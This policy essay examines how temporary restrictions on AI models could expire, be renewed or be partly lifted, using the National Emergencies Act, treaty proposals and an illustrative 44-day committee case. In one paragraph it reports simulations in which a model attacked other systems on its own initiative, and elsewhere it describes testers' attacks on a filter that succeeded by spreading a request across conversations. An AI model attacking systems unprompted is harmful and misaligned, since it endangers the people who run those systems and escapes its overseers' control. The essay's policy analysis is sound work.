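The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that the president renewed the Iran emergency again in November 2025. POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* reports that more than 40 emergencies are still in effect, and The Preamble's title gives the number as 48.

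Congress also lost its easiest way of ending a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act originally let the two houses end one by passing a resolution that the president did not have to sign. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such vetoes by Congress unconstitutional, so the president must now sign the resolution, or two thirds of each house must vote to override his veto. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182 to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds, and the emergency continued.

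By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and one had become law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Biden planned to. At least one of the others seems to have had an effect without becoming law. In 2005 President Bush withdrew his Hurricane Katrina proclamation, which had suspended wage rules for federal contractors, two weeks after a congressman introduced a resolution against it.

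Party leaders can also block a vote. In June 2021 the House switched off the Act's fast procedure for a resolution against the Covid-19 emergency. The sponsor introduced an identical resolution two days later, and the House switched off the procedure for that one too. In 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson tried to change the rules to avoid a vote on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. Members of his own party defeated the change, and the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House votes to slap back Trump's tariffs on Canada in rare bipartisan rebuke* (2026). The resolution still needed Senate approval and then Trump's signature. The Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs nine days after the House vote.

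Renewal becomes routine when the person who imposed a measure can renew it without new evidence and everyone else has to organise to stop it. Other policies and organisations also come to depend on the measure. Most of the long-running American emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions that many members of Congress support, so a vote to end the emergency over Iran would look like a vote to help Iran. Similarly, a rival that has taken over a restricted AI model's customers could come to depend on the order against it, as could a ministry team whose budget pays for the monitoring.

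One remedy is to make restrictions end unless they are renewed. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, H.R. 3908, would end an emergency after 20 sitting days unless Congress enacted a resolution approving it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a June draft, takes the same approach and restricts declaring an emergency again after Congress has failed to approve it. An AI committee could also refuse to consider any renewal without a technical assessment completed since the last vote. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) had to publish new reasons every three months, and its reporting rule ended after a year.

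### Finke's seven conditions

An expiry date forces a vote, but members still need to know what to look for. Finke examined seven types of relaxation condition for a treaty that limits AI development and graded them on four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, whether the condition preserves sovereignty, and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent. Sovereignty matters because a state that sees no lawful way out may break the treaty. He would put accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order depends on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

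| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
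| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A treaty without a relaxation condition can still end if every party agrees. If the treaty allows withdrawal after extraordinary events, one state can leave by explaining what has changed, but others may reject the explanation. Many governments still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The global project would replace competing companies with a single monitored effort, but Finke warns that any state whose participation the treaty required could keep the limits in force by staying out.

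Progress in preparedness is the only type rated highly for accuracy. It covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. Finke discusses mathematical proofs that a system can't produce harmful output, tests by well-paid attackers, and a complete account of the concepts a model uses internally. He thinks none of them is enough alone.

The last type postpones the problem. It follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they could agree on limits. Finke would reverse part of that example by imposing the limits at once and later writing the conditions for relaxing them.

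These grades are one researcher's judgement, and a few are debatable. The first type has a medium grade for precedent in the table but a low one in the paper's text. The grades for an absence of incidents also look too high. Finke himself says it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm, and that a period without incidents under restrictions may not show that AI would be safe without them.

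Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which the parties would have to accept. The conditions would cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic damage to society and AI that escapes control. If the parties can't agree on them, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. An extension also needs their consent, so the limits appear likely to lapse by default, and the government that likes them least would have the strongest position in the final months. Finke suggests letting a defined subset of the parties approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely.

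A state could leave earlier with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke based that period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built such a centre so far is about four months, so members would have time to respond.

All of this assumes a treaty among the NATO countries and China, and a cap on training compute that governments can raise in steps. Much of it doesn't suit an order that keeps one product offline for a few weeks. A company has no sovereignty to preserve, and nobody can found an organisation in that time. A period without incidents isn't evidence that the model is safe if nobody could use it. Verifiability should rank higher, because members who have three days to decide don't have time to argue about whether the company has met a condition.

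Writing the relaxation conditions later works well here too. A minister can't describe a sufficient repair on the evening of the attack, but the committee can probably do so within a week, once advisers have seen how the attack works. Finke also mentions restrictions that wouldn't need relaxation conditions because they describe the danger directly, such as a ban on systems that can carry out cyberattacks at a certain level unaided. An order could forbid the company to sell any version that can perform the water-utility attack, and it would immediately stop applying to a version that can't. The order would still need an expiry date, because the committee could have described the danger badly.

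### Two other plans for restarting

Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme in which developers resume only when the model reaches a safety threshold. They consider four options for who decides whether it has. Under a voluntary pause, each developer decides alone. Under a joint agreement, the developers decide together, which might break competition law. A single auditor working for all the developers could decide instead, or a regulator could decide on the auditor's recommendation. Alaga and Schuett find the single auditor especially promising because it would be reasonably independent and companies might accept it.

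They also think the decision needs judgement about technical, social and organisational facts, so whoever makes it should have discretion. This is realistic, but it leaves a company unsure what to fix. Discretion is easier to accept if the committee has already published what evidence it wants to see.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has drafted a treaty to prevent that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and let people keep using existing models. Their possible conditions for lifting the ban include:

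- a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems;
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligent systems;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
- a globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously.

They doubt that five years would be enough, whereas Finke's agreement would end after five years by default. The difference follows from their views of the danger. If a mistake would be fatal, it is reasonable to wait for a long record, which researchers can't build up in a short pause. But a few respected scientists who disagree could keep the ban in place indefinitely by blocking an "established consensus". Neither condition would help a committee decide about a filter, which takes days to test and which the company can replace if it fails.

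### Lifting part of a restriction

A committee can restore a model to selected users, with fewer tools, or under closer monitoring. The right choice depends on where the danger comes from. Limiting access to customers whose identity the company has checked works against outsiders who want to misuse the model, but does much less against a model that attacks other systems on its own initiative, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations. Removing internet access or the ability to run code would work better against such a model. Monitoring helps if the company can notice and stop an attack before it does much damage. That is plausible for a slow break-in, but much less so when the model gives a user harmful instructions, which the user can copy in a second.

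Partially lifting a restriction can leave small firms waiting a long time for access. The first customers to get a model back are usually large organisations with lawyers and security staff, as with the approved list for Mythos 5. These organisations are best able to press for full release, but they have less reason to do so once they have access. Each stage should therefore have its own expiry date.

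### Why lifting may need stronger evidence

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming might be higher than the threshold for pausing, with harder and more varied tests. One reason is that by then the company will have spent weeks repairing the exact fault that testers found, so passing the old test is weaker evidence of safety than passing it the first time would have been.

Chance is another reason to set the threshold for restricting a model well above the threshold for restoring it. Suppose a filter lets through 1.5% of skilled attacks and advisers make 300 attempts every month, so that an average of 4.5 succeed. If the committee restricts the model at five or more successes and restores it at four or fewer, each month's result is close to a coin toss, and customers could lose and regain the model several times a year even though nothing about it had changed. If the committee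 instead restricts at nine or more and restores at three or fewer, the same filter has only about a 4% chance each month of triggering a new restriction once the model is back in use.

The objection is that this is unfair. A rival's product with an equally leaky filter stays on sale because it never scored nine, while the restricted company has to get its score down to three. No answer fully meets this objection, but the committee can reduce the unfairness by testing the rival too.

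The higher bar also makes sense only if the danger was real. If advisers find that the original report was wrong, for instance because the attacker used a stolen password and the model played no part, the restriction should end at once. Otherwise a company would have to pass harder tests because of someone else's mistake.

### One model over 44 days

The procedure might work like this in the water-utility case, though the results here are invented. The ministry switches the model off on a Monday evening for 30 days and sends the committee its evidence the next morning. Approved researchers keep access. On day 7 the committee publishes two conditions for a full return. Independent testers must make 3,000 attempts on the version customers would use, all of which must fail, and the company must cut off a simulated attacker within an hour.

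The first review is on day 10. Advisers have reproduced the attack, and two rival products refused to help with it, so the order protects people. The company can't yet disable the dangerous tools separately. The committee votes 13 to 2 to continue the order.

The new filter arrives on day 21. It stops all of the testers' first 300 attempts, which suggests a success rate below 1%. On day 24 the committee restores the model to 2,000 customers whose identities the company has checked, but without the tools that let it act on other people's computers. By day 29 the testers have finished 3,000 attempts and two have succeeded, both by spreading a request over several conversations. The true rate could be as high as about 0.2%. The company passes its drill in 40 minutes but has failed the first condition.

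On day 30 the members split nine to six in favor of renewal, one vote short of the number needed. If the chairman asked only whether to renew, the full model would have to go back to everyone that night. Five of the nine want to keep the full order, but four would prefer a narrower one that returns the model to all customers and limits the dangerous tools to verified ones. Two of the six opponents would also accept the narrower order. The other four opponents want to end the restriction entirely, but prefer the narrower order to the full one.

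The committee therefore votes 11 to 4 for the narrower order over ending the restriction, which is more than the required two thirds, and the order runs for another 14 days. Members would also have chosen it over the full order by 10 to 5, so it could have passed as a partial lifting if the default had been to continue the full order. The default decides the outcome only if the chairman does not offer the option that most members can accept.

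By day 44 the company has closed the gap between conversations. The testers make another 3,000 attempts on the new version, and every attempt fails. The committee votes 14 to 1 to lift the rest of the order. It also asks the company to report suspicious use for three months, as WHO may keep recommendations in place after an emergency ends to detect a recurrence.

### People who don't want a temporary restriction

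Some people object to the whole procedure because they think the most dangerous systems should never come back for review. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Casar wrote, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams.

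Repeated reviews increase the chance of a wrong release. If a committee has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a catastrophic system at each review, and the reviews are independent, at least one wrong release is about 40% likely over ten reviews. This is a strong argument against letting companies reapply every few months when the danger is irreversible.

Even under a permanent ban, somebody would have to judge whether a particular model surpassed human abilities, using the same unreliable tests, and the company would say that it didn't. A later Congress could also repeal the ban. The bill's temporary pause has a different weakness: it would end once regulations exist, whether or not they work. Casar and Sanders could keep their permanent ban on superintelligence and still use a committee for the water-utility model, which is dangerous in an ordinary way and useful to many people.

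Others don't want any binding slowdown. Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and the Trump administration has said it prefers working with companies. Amodei, who wants much more regulation than the White House, also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

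Opponents of binding restrictions can point to the National Emergencies Act, under which Congress was required to review emergencies but skipped almost all of the reviews and left dozens of emergencies running. A company therefore has good reason to doubt any promise that a new emergency power will be temporary. A restriction on American models might also send customers to foreign ones that are no safer. This concern is much more serious for a long national halt in training than for a three-week suspension of one product. The researchers who proposed the ten-year chip plan accept that it applies to their plan, and told Nautilus that they studied only a pause that the United States and China both want and can each verify.

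Officials who refuse to create an emergency brake may still stop a model. The same administration halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and set no expiry date. An AI company head who opposes emergency restrictions would have been better off with a law that ended the order after 30 days unless ten of the committee's 15 members agreed to renew it.
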